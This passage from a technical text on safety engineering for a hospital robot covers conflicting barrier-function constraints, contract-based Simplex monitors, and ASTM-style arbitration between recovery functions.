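Barrier functions can also conflict. Suppose the hospital robot is in a narrow corridor and a person walks towards it from each end at 1.0 m/s, each with *h* = 0.6 m. With *α* = 0.5, *h* may fall by at most 0.3 m/s, so the robot must back away from each person at 0.7 m/s or more, which it can do for either person but not for both. Hobbs and colleagues require that some command always satisfies the conditions, but their printed formula checks each condition separately, so this case would pass. An engineer has to prove that a single command satisfies all the conditions together.

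*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes a more systematic way to combine monitors. Each component has a contract listing what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees, and its switching rule follows from that contract. On the hospital robot, a speed limiter could guarantee at most 1.0 m/s, and Stop could assume that limit and guarantee a halt before contact. The engineer checks that each assumption matches another component's guarantee, including when a backup is in control. This check would have exposed the fast delivery layer's conflict with Stop at the design stage. Contracts do not help when two guarantees cannot both be kept, as in the fire doorway.

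ASTM's standard is stricter. If several monitors recommend different recoveries, an arbitrator must choose one, and if several recovery functions are available, the designer must rank them by priority. The standard covers aircraft with several independent monitoring systems only if those systems never compete to control the same output. On a small robot with one pair of driven wheels, nearly every monitor controls the same output, so the designer would need a single monitoring system with an arbitrator.

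That arbitrator has a much smaller task than the one in a subsumption architecture. Three recovery functions form three pairs that could conflict, whereas ten behaviours form 45, and the designer can keep the recovery functions simple. But the safety case has to justify which function the arbitrator chooses in every state where two could be needed at once. Some of those states may have no safe choice, so the robot would have to avoid entering them.
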